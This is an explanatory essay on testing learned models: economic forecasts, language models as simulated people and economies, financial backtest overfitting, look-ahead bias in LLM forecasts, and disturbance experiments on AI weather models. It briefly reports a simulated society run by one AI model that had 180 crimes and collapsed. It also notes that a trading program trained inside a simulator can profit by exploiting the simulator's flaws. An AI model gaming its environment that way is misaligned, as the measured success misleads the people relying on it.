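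share of *i* = *e*^*V*(*i*) / (sum of *e*^*V* over all the options)

If driving has a value of 2 and the bus a value of 1, 73 per cent of commuters drive and 27 per cent take the bus. If a planned railway with a value of 0 is added to the sum, its predicted share is 9 per cent. The model can predict the share of a railway that nobody has ridden because it describes each option by its features rather than by its name. Marschak's adviser similarly treated a new hotel tax as a price rise.

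McFadden's figures, which Access Magazine (2002) published in his own account of the work, were these:

| Journeys to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15 per cent. McFadden's was far better, though its near-perfect match must be partly luck, since the same model was four percentage points out on driving alone. The formula also has a known weakness, which is that it predicts the railway will draw passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares, whereas bus passengers are probably more willing to switch to a train. This would make a forecast too high for buses and too low for driving alone. Both errors appear in the table, although they may have other causes.

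The thesis requires this kind of test, because the model had to predict the effect of an intervention and its makers could not adjust it to the result. This is only one result, but Andrews and colleagues note that their method could estimate how far to trust such forecasts if researchers had many comparable cases with data from before and after a change.

A randomised experiment gives a cleaner result to compare a model with. In the late 1990s, Mexico's government began paying poor families whose children attended school, and chose at random which villages would get the money first. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) built a structural model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children. They fitted it using only data from before the payments began. This was possible because children's wages varied, and paying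 a family for school attendance changes its choice in much the same way as a fall in the wage the child gives up to attend.

The model's predictions tracked the results of the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare payment schedules that the government had not tried, which the experiment alone could not do, and found one that should raise schooling further at a similar cost. The model's accurate predictions support their advice, but less strongly the more a proposed schedule differs from the one the government tested. They also worked after the experiment, so readers have to trust that knowing the results didn't influence their choices, which was not a worry with BART.

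LaLonde's 1986 study of job training shows how far economists can go wrong without an experiment. The US programme he studied had randomly offered work experience to people with poor job prospects, and it raised men's yearly earnings by roughly $900. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from ordinary surveys, as economists must when they have no experiment. In a raw comparison with one survey sample, the programme appeared to lower men's earnings by more than $15,000, because typical men in the survey earned far more to begin with. Statistical corrections reduced such errors, but the answers still varied widely from method to method, and an economist with only the survey data for comparison would not have known which to believe. Heckman replied that checks on earlier data could have ruled out some of the bad methods, which supports making such checks but does not justify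 skipping the experiment.

To help competition authorities judge a proposed merger, economists can estimate how readily customers switch between products, assume that each firm sets its most profitable prices, and calculate how much prices would rise under a single owner. Craig Peters's *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation* (2006) compared such calculations with what happened to fares after several American airline mergers in the 1980s, and found that the standard simulations were often inaccurate. Peters traced much of the error to changes in costs or to airlines not competing as the model assumed, rather than to the model's account of passengers. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (2016), by Jonas Björnerstedt and Frank Verboven, studied a merger of Swedish painkiller makers that raised their prices by about 40 per cent. The simulation correctly predicted a large rise by the merging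 firms but underestimated how much rivals would raise theirs.

These checks are less impressive than a forecast made in advance, but they show why being able to read a model is useful. When an airline simulation fails, an economist can find out which assumption was wrong and correct it before the next merger, but a failed forecast from the rent program doesn't show the council what to correct.

### Language models as simulated people

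Researchers can also test policies on simulated people, by describing a person and a situation to a language model and having it answer as that person would. John Horton (2023) tried this with well-known experiments in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*. *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper* (2025) summarises his results: like real participants, the simulated people preferred to leave things as they were and cared about fairness as well as profit. The weakness of such a test is that the model may have been trained on accounts of the original experiments.

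Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) reduced this problem in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, to predict 476 effects from 70 survey experiments on Americans. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and it was no lower for studies that were unpublished when the model's training ended. But a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted sizes are accurate. A model that predicted twice the true value of every effect would have a correlation of 1, and GPT-4 tended to overestimate effects. A council could use such a model to choose the more persuasive of two leaflets, but should be more cautious about its estimate of how many landlords a leaflet would persuade.

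Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) simulated particular individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each and giving the transcripts to a language model. The simulations predicted people's answers to a long social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers, a simulation at this level gets 68 per cent right. Like completeness, this measure allows for the part of people's behaviour that nobody could predict.

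These early studies mostly used existing models without training them further. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a model on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The result, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than nearly all of the specialised psychological models they compared it with. It also did well on some tests of transfer, in which they changed the story around a task, altered its structure or used an unfamiliar kind of task, so Centaur is an unusually successful black box.

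Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions reflect the reasons for people's choices. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) tested its short-term memory in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. Centaur repeated up to 256 digits, while people can typically repeat about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) changed the instructions so that the right response was to pick one stated option. Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it was relying on patterns in the answers. Binz and colleagues can fairly reply that nobody trained Centaur on such tests. But a new policy also changes people's instructions, so the council would need simulated landlords that respond to the new tax law.

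*SocioVerse2* (2026) extends the tests from single choices to whole populations. It uses simulated households to estimate a consumer confidence index and simulated firms to estimate a business activity index. In each simulated month, the agents see only information available at the time. Some of the test months fall after the end of the language model's training, so it cannot recall the answers for those months. The researchers also remove parts of what the agents carry over from month to month, to see which parts matter. The test is well designed, but it does not show whether the model can predict the effect of a policy.

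Mi and colleagues simulate households that learn from data about real ones. They report that the distributions of simulated and real household consumption overlap by 94.9 per cent, but that changes in individual households, especially in hours worked, were harder to predict. A simulation could swap every rich household's spending with a poor one's and still have a perfect overlap, but someone planning a tax on certain households needs to know how those households will respond. Mi and colleagues also used their simulation to choose tax policies, which raised simulated GDP after a shock by 10.29 per cent compared with policies that a language model chose directly. That gain would carry over to a real economy only if the simulation models the effects of taxes correctly.

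Another check is to replace the language model and see whether the result holds. A start-up ran five simulated societies, each with a different AI model in charge, and got very different outcomes (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*). The society run by Grok had 180 crimes and died out within four days. Differences this large must come at least partly from the AI models and not from anything about human societies.

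Simulated landlords could still be useful to the council because, unlike the rent program, they could respond to a written proposal, such as the one to exempt flats where a relative sometimes sleeps. Some would probably claim a relative who doesn't exist. This would help the council find the loophole, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many real landlords would use it.

### Two simulated futures

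Two exercises from 2026 apply these approaches to how AI will change the US economy by 2030, which nobody can check yet. In one, Strange Loop Canon's *World 2030*, AI agents play nine groups, including AI labs, large employers, banks, workers and the Federal Reserve. In each six-month turn, the groups all move at the same time without seeing one another's choices, and a referee works out the result under fixed accounting rules. After a shared start, the simulation splits into three branches: one with no shock, one with a credit crisis in 2028, and one in which insurers and courts begin to accept automatic proofs that computer code is safe.

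*World 2030* calls results that appear in all three branches "invariants", using the word more loosely than economists do for structural models. For example, entry-level office hiring falls by about 40 per cent in each branch. But the branches share the same starting figures, rules and first turns, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent models would be.

The accounting rules are the part that a reader can check. One of them makes inflation a weighted average:

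inflation = 0.95 × physical price rise + 0.05 × digital price rise

In the branch without a shock, physical prices rise by 2.93 per cent in 2030 and digital prices fall by 3.60 per cent. The rule combines these into inflation of 2.60 per cent, which matches the published figure. A headline finding, that cheap digital goods hardly lower inflation, comes largely from this rule, because even a 20 per cent annual fall in digital prices would take only one percentage point off inflation. The fall in hiring depends instead on how the agents chose to act, and no equation connects it to an assumption that a reader could change. Similarly, technology shares end higher after the credit crisis than without it, at 85 compared with 78 on an index that starts at 100. *World 2030* attributes this to a quick crash clearing bad debts. But each branch was run only once, so the gap could as easily reflect chance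 differences in what the agents did. Finding out would require many more runs, preferably with different AI models.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, takes the opposite approach. It sets out equations for how AI affects output, wages and jobs, and lists every parameter with its source or the assumption behind it. It presents three scenarios without probabilities and says they are not predictions. Much of the result for GDP depends on three numbers: the share of tasks that AI can affect (*m*), the share of the work on those tasks for which people use it (*d*), and the gain in productivity when they do (*a*, in logarithms).

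| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *d* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *a* | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| *m* × *d* × *a* | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

The fourth row shows why the scenarios differ so much, since its product is twenty times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lets people enter their own expectations and see the economy the equations imply.

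Readable equations also make it easier to find the assumptions that matter most. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the return on capital rises by 1 per cent, investors supply 3 per cent more capital. As The State of AI points out, the paper also includes runs with half that response. In those runs, average wages end up below where they would have been without AI, by 9.2 per cent in the extreme scenario and 1.6 per cent in the substantial one. According to Anthropic's public page, average wages rise in all three scenarios, but this is true only under the 3 per cent assumption.

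The equations are readable, as those in the airline simulations were, but they may still be wrong. They leave out business cycles, financial crises and robots, and they don't follow individual workers. Economists who reviewed a draft questioned whether jobs exposed to AI will shrink at all.

The equations do allow an early test, though GDP will be little help before 2028 because almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. One possible early sign is the share of the economy's work for which people use AI (*m* × *d*), which the paper estimates was about 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. On the paper's S-shaped curves, that share should reach roughly 2 per cent by the start of 2028 in the modest scenario,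 4 per cent in the substantial one and 7 per cent in the extreme one. Surveys of firms and workers can measure it, at least approximately. If AI spread as fast as in the extreme scenario but output hardly responded, economists would know to look for the error in the equations or in the assumed gain per task. But if office hiring in 2028 turned out nothing like *World 2030*, its readers could not tell whether the error lay in the rules, the starting figures or the way the AI agents imagined that employers behave.

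## How is a model's understanding of a financial market tested?

Forecasts of share prices can be checked every day, whereas it can take years to find out whether a forecast of a tax's effects was right. People who forecast share prices well can make money, but profit is a much weaker test of whether someone with a model understands a market than it seems.

A trading program can make money without containing an account of why prices move. Suppose a supplier offers the council's pension fund a program that would have made money in nine of the past ten years. The profit may come from taking a risk, such as insuring other investors against a crash, which brings in a steady income until a crash comes. It may come from buying a few thousandths of a second after good news, before slower traders can. Or the supplier may have tried many programs on the same ten years and offered the fund the luckiest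 one. Even a real pattern may fade once other investors trade on it, as published stock predictors did.

### The Sharpe ratio

Investors usually adjust profit for risk with a measure named after the economist William Sharpe:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns

The excess return is what an investment earns above a safe alternative, such as short-term government debt. The standard deviation measures how much that return varies. A fund that beats the safe alternative by 8 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a ratio of 0.5 (8 divided by 16). *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ratio, 0.51, for the whole US stock market from 1931 to 2020.

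The ratio in a fund's records will differ from its true ratio because of luck. Over *T* years, the standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is about 1/√*T* for ratios of this size. For a true ratio of 0.5 to stand two standard errors above zero,

0.5 = 2/√*T*, so *T* = 16 years

*How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) sets a stricter standard of 99.9 per cent confidence, which takes 43 years of returns to reach. One year of returns is almost useless for telling a good fund from a worthless one. If returns follow a bell curve, a fund with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 31 per cent chance of doing worse than the safe alternative in any one year, while a fund with a true ratio of zero has a 50 per cent chance of beating it.

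The ratio also reflects only the risks that appear in the records. If a program insured others against crashes and none occurred for ten years, it would have steady returns and a high ratio despite its exposure to crash losses.

### Backtest overfitting

A supplier can run a rule on past data in seconds, and can therefore try thousands. *Backtest overfitting* is the choice of a rule because it happens to suit the accidents of the past. Statisticians can calculate how good the best of *N* worthless rules will look on average, if the rules are independent of one another:

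average best ratio ≈ (1/√*T*) × [0.42 × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + 0.58 × *z*(1 − 1/(2.72*N*))]

Here *z*(*p*) is the number of standard errors that a result following a bell curve stays below with probability *p*. For 100 rules, the two values of *z* are 2.33 and 2.68, and the expression in brackets equals 2.53. Multiplying this by 1/√*T*, which is 0.316 for ten years, gives an average ratio of 0.80 for the best of 100 worthless rules.

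| Worthless rules tried on ten years of data | Average ratio of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 |

Someone who tries ten useless rules can therefore expect to find one that looks about as good as the stock market.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the *deflated Sharpe ratio*. It compares a rule with the best that luck would have produced rather than with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) gives the formula as

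DSR = Φ( (*SR* − *SR*₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *γ*₃*SR* + (*γ*₄ − 1)*SR*²/4) )

where *SR* is the rule's ratio per period, *SR*₀ the average best ratio from luck, and *T* the number of periods. Φ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The skewness *γ*₃ is negative for a strategy with many small gains and a few large losses, and the kurtosis *γ*₄ is high when extreme returns are common. Both features lower the score of a program that sells crash insurance, provided that the data include a crash.

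A rule with a yearly ratio of 1 over ten years of monthly returns that follow a bell curve scores 99.9 per cent if nobody tried any other rule. If it is the best of 100 rules tried, it scores only 71 per cent, well below the 95 per cent that statisticians usually want. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* applies the correction to a project with 545 recorded trials and 139 days of test data. Luck alone would have given the best of that many trials a ratio of about 0.26 a day, or roughly 4 a year, and none of the project's strategies came near that.

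The correction requires an accurate count of trials, which most suppliers don't keep. Near-copies of one rule shouldn't count as separate trials, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent trials. It also estimates a *probability of backtest overfitting*. An analyst divides the past data into blocks, picks the rule that does best on half of them, and ranks it against the other rules on the remaining blocks. The analyst repeats this for every way of choosing half the blocks. The estimate is the fraction of these splits in which the chosen rule ranks in the bottom half of the rules. If all the rules are worthless, this fraction is about one half.

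Corrections for multiple trials cannot detect a mistake in the backtest program itself. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass all of them and still show materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs.

### 12,000 parameters and twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that a model with 12,000 parameters and twelve months of data can forecast better than a simple one, even though it sounds like an extreme case of overfitting. They started with 15 predictors of the US stock market, such as dividends relative to prices, interest rates and the market's own return in the previous month. They combined these with random weights and took sines and cosines of the results to create as many as 12,000 new variables. Every month, they fitted a formula with one coefficient for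 each variable to the most recent returns, sometimes only the last twelve, and invested in the market in proportion to the forecast.

Kelly and colleagues argue that forecasts can improve as the number of coefficients grows. With twelve coefficients and twelve returns, usually only one set of coefficients fits the past exactly, and it tends to give wild forecasts. With 12,000 coefficients, countless sets fit exactly, and the method chooses the one with the smallest coefficients, which gives steadier forecasts. A larger model can also come closer to the true relationship, whatever its shape. They proved that, under certain conditions, expected performance on new data keeps rising as the model gets larger.

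In data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio was up to about 0.47 higher than that of holding the market, a difference nearly three standard errors above zero. The strategy reduced its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period. But in most versions, its forecasts had a larger average error than a constant guess. Kelly and colleagues reply that an investor can still profit from a forecast that gets the direction right but is far too large, despite its large error.

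Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but denies that it learned how from the data. When a model of this kind has more coefficients than observations, its forecast is always a weighted average of the returns it was fitted to, here the last twelve. The weights depend on how similar each past month's predictors are to today's. For this model, the similarity of two months is roughly

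exp(−2*d*²)

where *d* is the distance between their predictor values. Two months at a distance of 0.1 have a similarity of 0.98, and two at a distance of 1 have a similarity of only 0.14.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so last month is nearly always the most similar to the present. The model therefore gives recent returns the most weight and invests more after the market has risen, a strategy called *momentum*. When the predictors are volatile, no past month looks much like the present, so the weights shrink and the model invests less. Nagel thinks this is why the model seemed to anticipate recessions.

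To check, Nagel wrote a rule that anyone can read. It gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. He judged both strategies by their *information ratio*, which is like a Sharpe ratio for the part of the return that holding the market doesn't account for. The simple rule scored 0.39 and the large model 0.26. After he controlled for the simple rule, about two thirds of the large model's extra return disappeared and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

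He also changed the data to see whether the model would adapt. First he altered the returns so that rises tended to reverse. A model that learned from the data should have stopped buying after rises, but this one kept buying, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. Then, with the original returns, he scrambled the predictors by randomly flipping the sign of each unexpected monthly change. This removed most of their information about future returns but kept them slow-moving, with the same calm and volatile periods. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23.

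Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answered that such challenges have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides by 양 (2025), summarises their replies that a model should be expected to miss the pattern if someone changes the returns but not the predictors, and that Nagel's simple rule distils the large model rather than refuting it. They also ran a test with artificial predictors that were as slow-moving as the real ones but unrelated to returns, and the model's forecasting power vanished. Nagel convincingly answers that these artificial predictors had no calm and volatile periods, so the test also removed the feature that he thinks makes the strategy profitable.

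Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They added the constant term that Kelly and colleagues had left out of the model, then compared the revised model with a plain average of the last twelve months' returns.

| Sharpe ratio | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 variables | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Twelve-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
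| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

A strategy with a lower ratio than the market can still be worth combining with it if the two make money at different times. The large model passed that test over the whole period, but so did the twelve-month average, and the model added nothing statistically significant to the average. Guo and colleagues built meaningless models by matching returns with predictors from randomly chosen other periods, and about two thirds of these had a higher ratio than the real model.

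*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kılıç, 2026) reports that the method had little more success with currencies. With one set of economic predictors, it forecast three of eight currencies significantly better than assuming no change, and with another set, only one. Some trading strategies reached a ratio of nearly 0.4, but these gains collapsed when Kılıç added a constant term. Kılıç concludes that the method works as designed but that these predictors contain almost no signal.

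For the model fitted to twelve months, Nagel has the better of the argument. He doesn't reject large models in general, and he points to a related method for choosing among many individual shares that did much better with 360 months of data than with 12. That is what one would expect if it was learning something. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that failed forecasts can even hide predictability. Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, a commentary on their paper, gives the result as

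*R*²(best possible) ≥ (*R*²(achieved) + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

where *L* is the loss from overfitting. If a model achieves −5 per cent on new data and *L* is 10 per cent, a perfect forecaster would achieve at least 4.5 per cent. The bound would show that there is something to learn about the market, though not that anybody has learned it.

The dispute also shows why the source of a profit matters to an investor. Nearly all the gains Nagel examined came before the 1970s. An investor who thought the model had learned to foresee recessions would have had no reason to expect the gains to stop, but one who knew it was following recent trends could have checked whether such trends still tended to continue.

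### Forecasts or memories

Backtests of language models have a different problem, *look-ahead bias*, which occurs when a forecast uses information that nobody had at the time. Suppose the fund's trustees ask a model trained on text up to 2023 to forecast airline shares from the news of January 2020. Its training text covers the pandemic, so a correct forecast may come from recall of what happened.

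*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a test that needs no access to the training data. It estimates how likely the model is to recall the period in question, then fits an equation of roughly this form:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + *c* × (forecast × recall)

If *c* is positive, forecasts match outcomes best where the model is most likely to have memorized them. This could also happen without memorization, because the model may have more information about famous companies and reason better about them. The period after the training data end, which is December 2023 for the model in this study, provides a stronger test. The measure of recall dropped sharply, and for 2024 *c* was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study concludes that memory accounts for a "non-trivial share" of the model's apparent forecasting ability.

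*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) sets out four further checks for currency forecasts. The first two test whether the model can identify when an economic figure came out, and whether it has memorised how such figures were related to later currency returns. The third compares two language models over a period covered by only one model's training data. The fourth builds a portfolio purely from the model's recall of past returns, and a forecasting strategy has to beat that portfolio to count as more than memory.

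Researchers can also prevent the problem by training a model only on text from before a certain date. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes one such attempt, DatedGPT. A twenty-year backtest needs a series of such models, each with a later cut-off, and the early ones have less text to learn from. Songrun He and colleagues trained such a series in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). Portfolios based on their models' analysis of financial news had Sharpe ratios comparable to those from a much larger ordinary model, so they judged the bias modest in that task. Their result is compatible with the larger effect in the other study, because how much a model remembers depends on the task, the period and the question.

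### Simulated markets

A fund could query a learned simulator of the market to estimate what would happen if it tried to sell a tenth of its shares in one afternoon, which a forecast of tomorrow's price doesn't show. Traders send an exchange a stream of messages, called the *order flow*, that offer to buy, offer to sell or cancel an earlier offer. A learned simulator predicts the next message from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. An ordinary program then applies the exchange's rules to match buyers with sellers, and the result becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Microsoft's MarS is one such simulator. Another, *TradeFM* (2026), was trained on billions of transactions in US shares.

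The most common test is whether a simulated market has the same statistical regularities as a real one. In real markets, for example, extreme price changes are more frequent than a bell curve would predict, and volatile days tend to follow one another. The model in *MarketGPT* (2024) reproduced the mix of message types, the order sizes and the gaps between messages, and it generated realistic price and volume paths without being trained specifically to do so. But a recording of an old trading day would also pass this test, and its prices wouldn't respond to the fund's orders. Passing the test shows that a simulator resembles an undisturbed market but, as with the shop's sales records, doesn't show what an intervention would do.

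Researchers test an intervention when they inject a large order. They run the simulator many times from the same starting point, with and without the order, and compare the average prices. They can then see whether the effect matches what happens in real markets. Bence Tóth and colleagues, in *Anomalous Price Impact and the Critical Nature of Liquidity in Financial Markets* (2011), describe a regularity that holds for many of them:

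price change ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

If a share typically moves 2 per cent a day, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves its price by about 0.2 per cent, and an order four times as large moves it by about 0.4 per cent. A market model can be tested by checking whether orders in its simulations have the same effect on price, known as market impact. MarketGPT leaves such tests to future work, while TradeFM lists market impact among its model's uses.

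Even this comparison can mislead, because investors choose when to place real orders. If funds tend to buy on good news, the price would have risen somewhat without them, so a simulator that matched the records exactly would exaggerate the effect of an order unrelated to news. A broker could avoid this problem by choosing the timing of some orders at random.

The last check is whether the simulator helps people plan trades. A fund could train a program inside it to sell a large holding at low trading cost, perhaps by splitting the sale into small orders. If the fund tests the program only in that simulator, the program may succeed by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. For instance, if simulated buyers always returned after exactly a minute, the program would learn to wait for them.

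| Check | What people compare | Does it test an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical regularities | Simulated and real order flow that nobody has disturbed | No |
| An injected order | The order's effect in the simulator and the effects of real orders | Yes, but only roughly unless the timing of the real orders was random |
| Planning trades | The cost of planned and ordinary sales | Yes, if the fund carries out both in the real market |

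### Live trading

Live trials avoid look-ahead bias because the model can't have seen future prices in its training data. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on live prices and news. The models managed portfolios of US shares and of contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Models that people rated highly in conversation did not necessarily trade well.

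Fifty days is a very short trial, however. If all of them were trading days, out of about 252 in a year, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio would be about √(252/50) = 2.2. A model would need a yearly ratio of about 4.5, nine times that of the stock market, to be two standard errors above zero. By the formula for worthless rules, the best of 21 independent worthless traders would have an average ratio of about 4.3. The models probably held many of the same shares, which would lower that figure, but a ranking by profit over this period would still be very weak evidence of skill.

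*When Agents Trade* (2025) reports two months of live trading by several agents, programs that use a language model to gather information and decide what to buy. It concludes that the agents showed "genuine reasoning ability", which two months of profits can't establish. Its more useful finding is that replacing the language model inside an agent changed the results less than switching to a differently designed agent. Researchers can observe some differences between agents, such as how often they trade, much sooner than they can measure the agents' skill.

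A true ratio of 0.5 would need a trial of 16 years, and the model would be long out of date by then. Researchers can shorten the trial by having the model make many forecasts at once. If the model has a ratio of only 0.1 on each of 100 shares that move independently, the whole portfolio has a ratio of 0.1 × √100 = 1, and a four-year trial is enough. Real shares tend to rise and fall together, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent ones.

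### Do investors need causes?

López de Prado thinks better statistics alone won't solve these problems. *Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado, 2023) criticizes research on *factor investing*, in which investors choose shares by features that went with high returns in the past, such as a low price relative to profits. He objects that nearly all of this research reports associations without setting out which variables cause which. He argues that without a causal theory, the findings are "likely false", because researchers overfit their backtests and include the wrong variables.

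Lopez de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2024), in *The Case for Causal Factor Investing*, explain the second problem. Researchers tend to choose the variables that best account for returns, but the best fit can give the wrong answer. Suppose cheap shares do no better than expensive ones, and analysts upgrade a company when its shares are cheap or have risen, so that

upgrade score = cheapness + return

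A researcher who compares last year's returns with cheapness alone will correctly find no effect. If the researcher adds the upgrade score, the formula return = upgrade score − cheapness fits perfectly but wrongly implies that cheap shares do worse. Only a researcher who knows that returns affect upgrades would know to leave the score out.

CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Causality and Factor Investing* says that models that leave out causes may forecast well but can expose investors to risks they don't know about. An article from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investors, concludes that investing is "not merely a prediction problem". CFA Institute's response to that article, *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026), welcomes the emphasis on why a model works and treats the weight investors should give backtests as open to debate.

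A good reply to the stronger claim is that investors don't always need to know about causes. A small investor who buys a few shares doesn't noticeably change their price, so the investor's question is about seeing (what the price will be) rather than doing (how buying would change it). Just as the shop's manager could forecast sales without knowing whether promotions caused them, a pension fund with accurate forecasts of returns and risks could choose a good portfolio without knowing what causes either. The fund does need to know about causes if its own orders are large enough to move prices, or if it wants to judge whether a pattern will survive new regulations or new competitors.

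Causal stories are also easy to invent after a successful backtest, so the trustees should test something else that would be true if the supplier's story were right. For example, if prices follow trends because news spreads slowly among investors, the trends should be stronger in shares of companies that few analysts follow. The trustees can check that on shares the supplier never used.

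## What can be learned about an AI model by running and questioning it?

A pension fund or council that relies on a learned model has reason to understand both the model and the market it forecasts. The model is easier to study in one respect, because the official can run the rent program twice from the same starting point and change only the tax rate, while nobody can rerun the town's last three years without the tax. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what people can infer from observational records, but that limit doesn't apply here because anyone who can run the program can intervene on its inputs. Some outside tests, such as the inductive bias probe, involve retraining the model, and others reconstruct a world model from an agent's choices, but plain queries can reveal a good deal without either.

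### Changing one condition at a time

The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers freeze the model. Nobody adjusts its parameters, and its settings and any random numbers it uses stay the same throughout.
2. They prepare two inputs that differ in one condition, such as a tax rate of zero in one and 2 per cent in the other.
3. They run the model on both inputs and subtract one output from the other.
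4. They repeat this with other values of the condition and in other contexts, such as towns with different wages.
5. They fit a rule to the differences and test whether it predicts the model's responses in contexts they haven't used yet.

If *F*(*c*, *u*) is the model's output in context *c* when the condition has the value *u*, and *u*₀ is the starting value, then

response = *F*(*c*, *u*) − *F*(*c*, *u*₀)

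Suppose the rent program predicts an average rent of 1,000 with no tax, 980 with a tax of 2 per cent and 960 with a tax of 4 per cent. The obvious rule is that each percentage point lowers the predicted rent by 10, so a tax of 3 per cent should give 970. If the program returns 970, and the rule also works for a dozen other towns, the official has learned something general about the program. A failure in towns with low wages would show where the rule stops applying. The rule describes the program, and real landlords may respond quite differently.

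### Disturbing a weather model

AI weather models suit such experiments because they run quickly and physicists already know how the atmosphere responds to many disturbances. An early example is *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023), which studied Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei trained on 39 years of global weather data.

They first needed a background on which nothing happened. They took the average winter atmosphere *x̄*, worked out how the model *N* would change it in one step, and subtracted that change at every step:

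*x*(next) = *N*(*x*(now)) − [*N*(*x̄*) − *x̄*]

If *x*(now) is the average atmosphere, so is *x*(next). Any movement must therefore come from a disturbance that the researchers add.

One of the four disturbances Hakim and Masanam added to Pangu-Weather was an area of low pressure over the North Pacific with no wind around it. In the real atmosphere, air starts to flow towards a low, and the Earth's rotation then turns it until it circles the low. In Pangu-Weather, the wind blew inwards at about 5 metres per second after one hour, had turned clockwise after three, and ran nearly parallel to the pressure pattern after six. In another experiment, tropical lows in the Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hectopascals deep, or half a per cent of normal air pressure. One storm grew rapidly but died away when Hakim and Masanam removed the water vapour.

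The researchers expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the model's training prevented that. This didn't happen in any of the four experiments, and they concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics. But they judged the results mostly by eye and against earlier research, and didn't run the same disturbances through a physics-based model.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared the AI model Pangu-Weather with a physics-based model and found that it did not reproduce the effect. The butterfly effect is the very fast growth of tiny errors, which begins in storm clouds, spreads to larger scales and limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Selz and Craig reduced the usual uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere to a thousandth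 and ran five forecasts from slightly different starting points. After three days, the variance of the winds across Pangu-Weather's forecasts had grown only about threefold and was some 100,000 times smaller than in the physics-based model. With starting errors of the usual size, the two models roughly agreed.

These conclusions about Pangu-Weather are compatible, since a model can respond realistically to a large disturbance but not to a tiny one. They also show that what researchers learn from running a model depends heavily on which disturbances they think to try.

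### Later weather tests

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on six AI models and looked for six signs of the effect. Some models showed none of the signs. In others, tiny errors grew fast, but more or less evenly over the globe rather than where it was raining. In two models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the fast growth vanished when the models ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, which showed that it was numerical noise. Someone who measured only the speed of growth would have wrongly concluded that these models contained the relevant physics.

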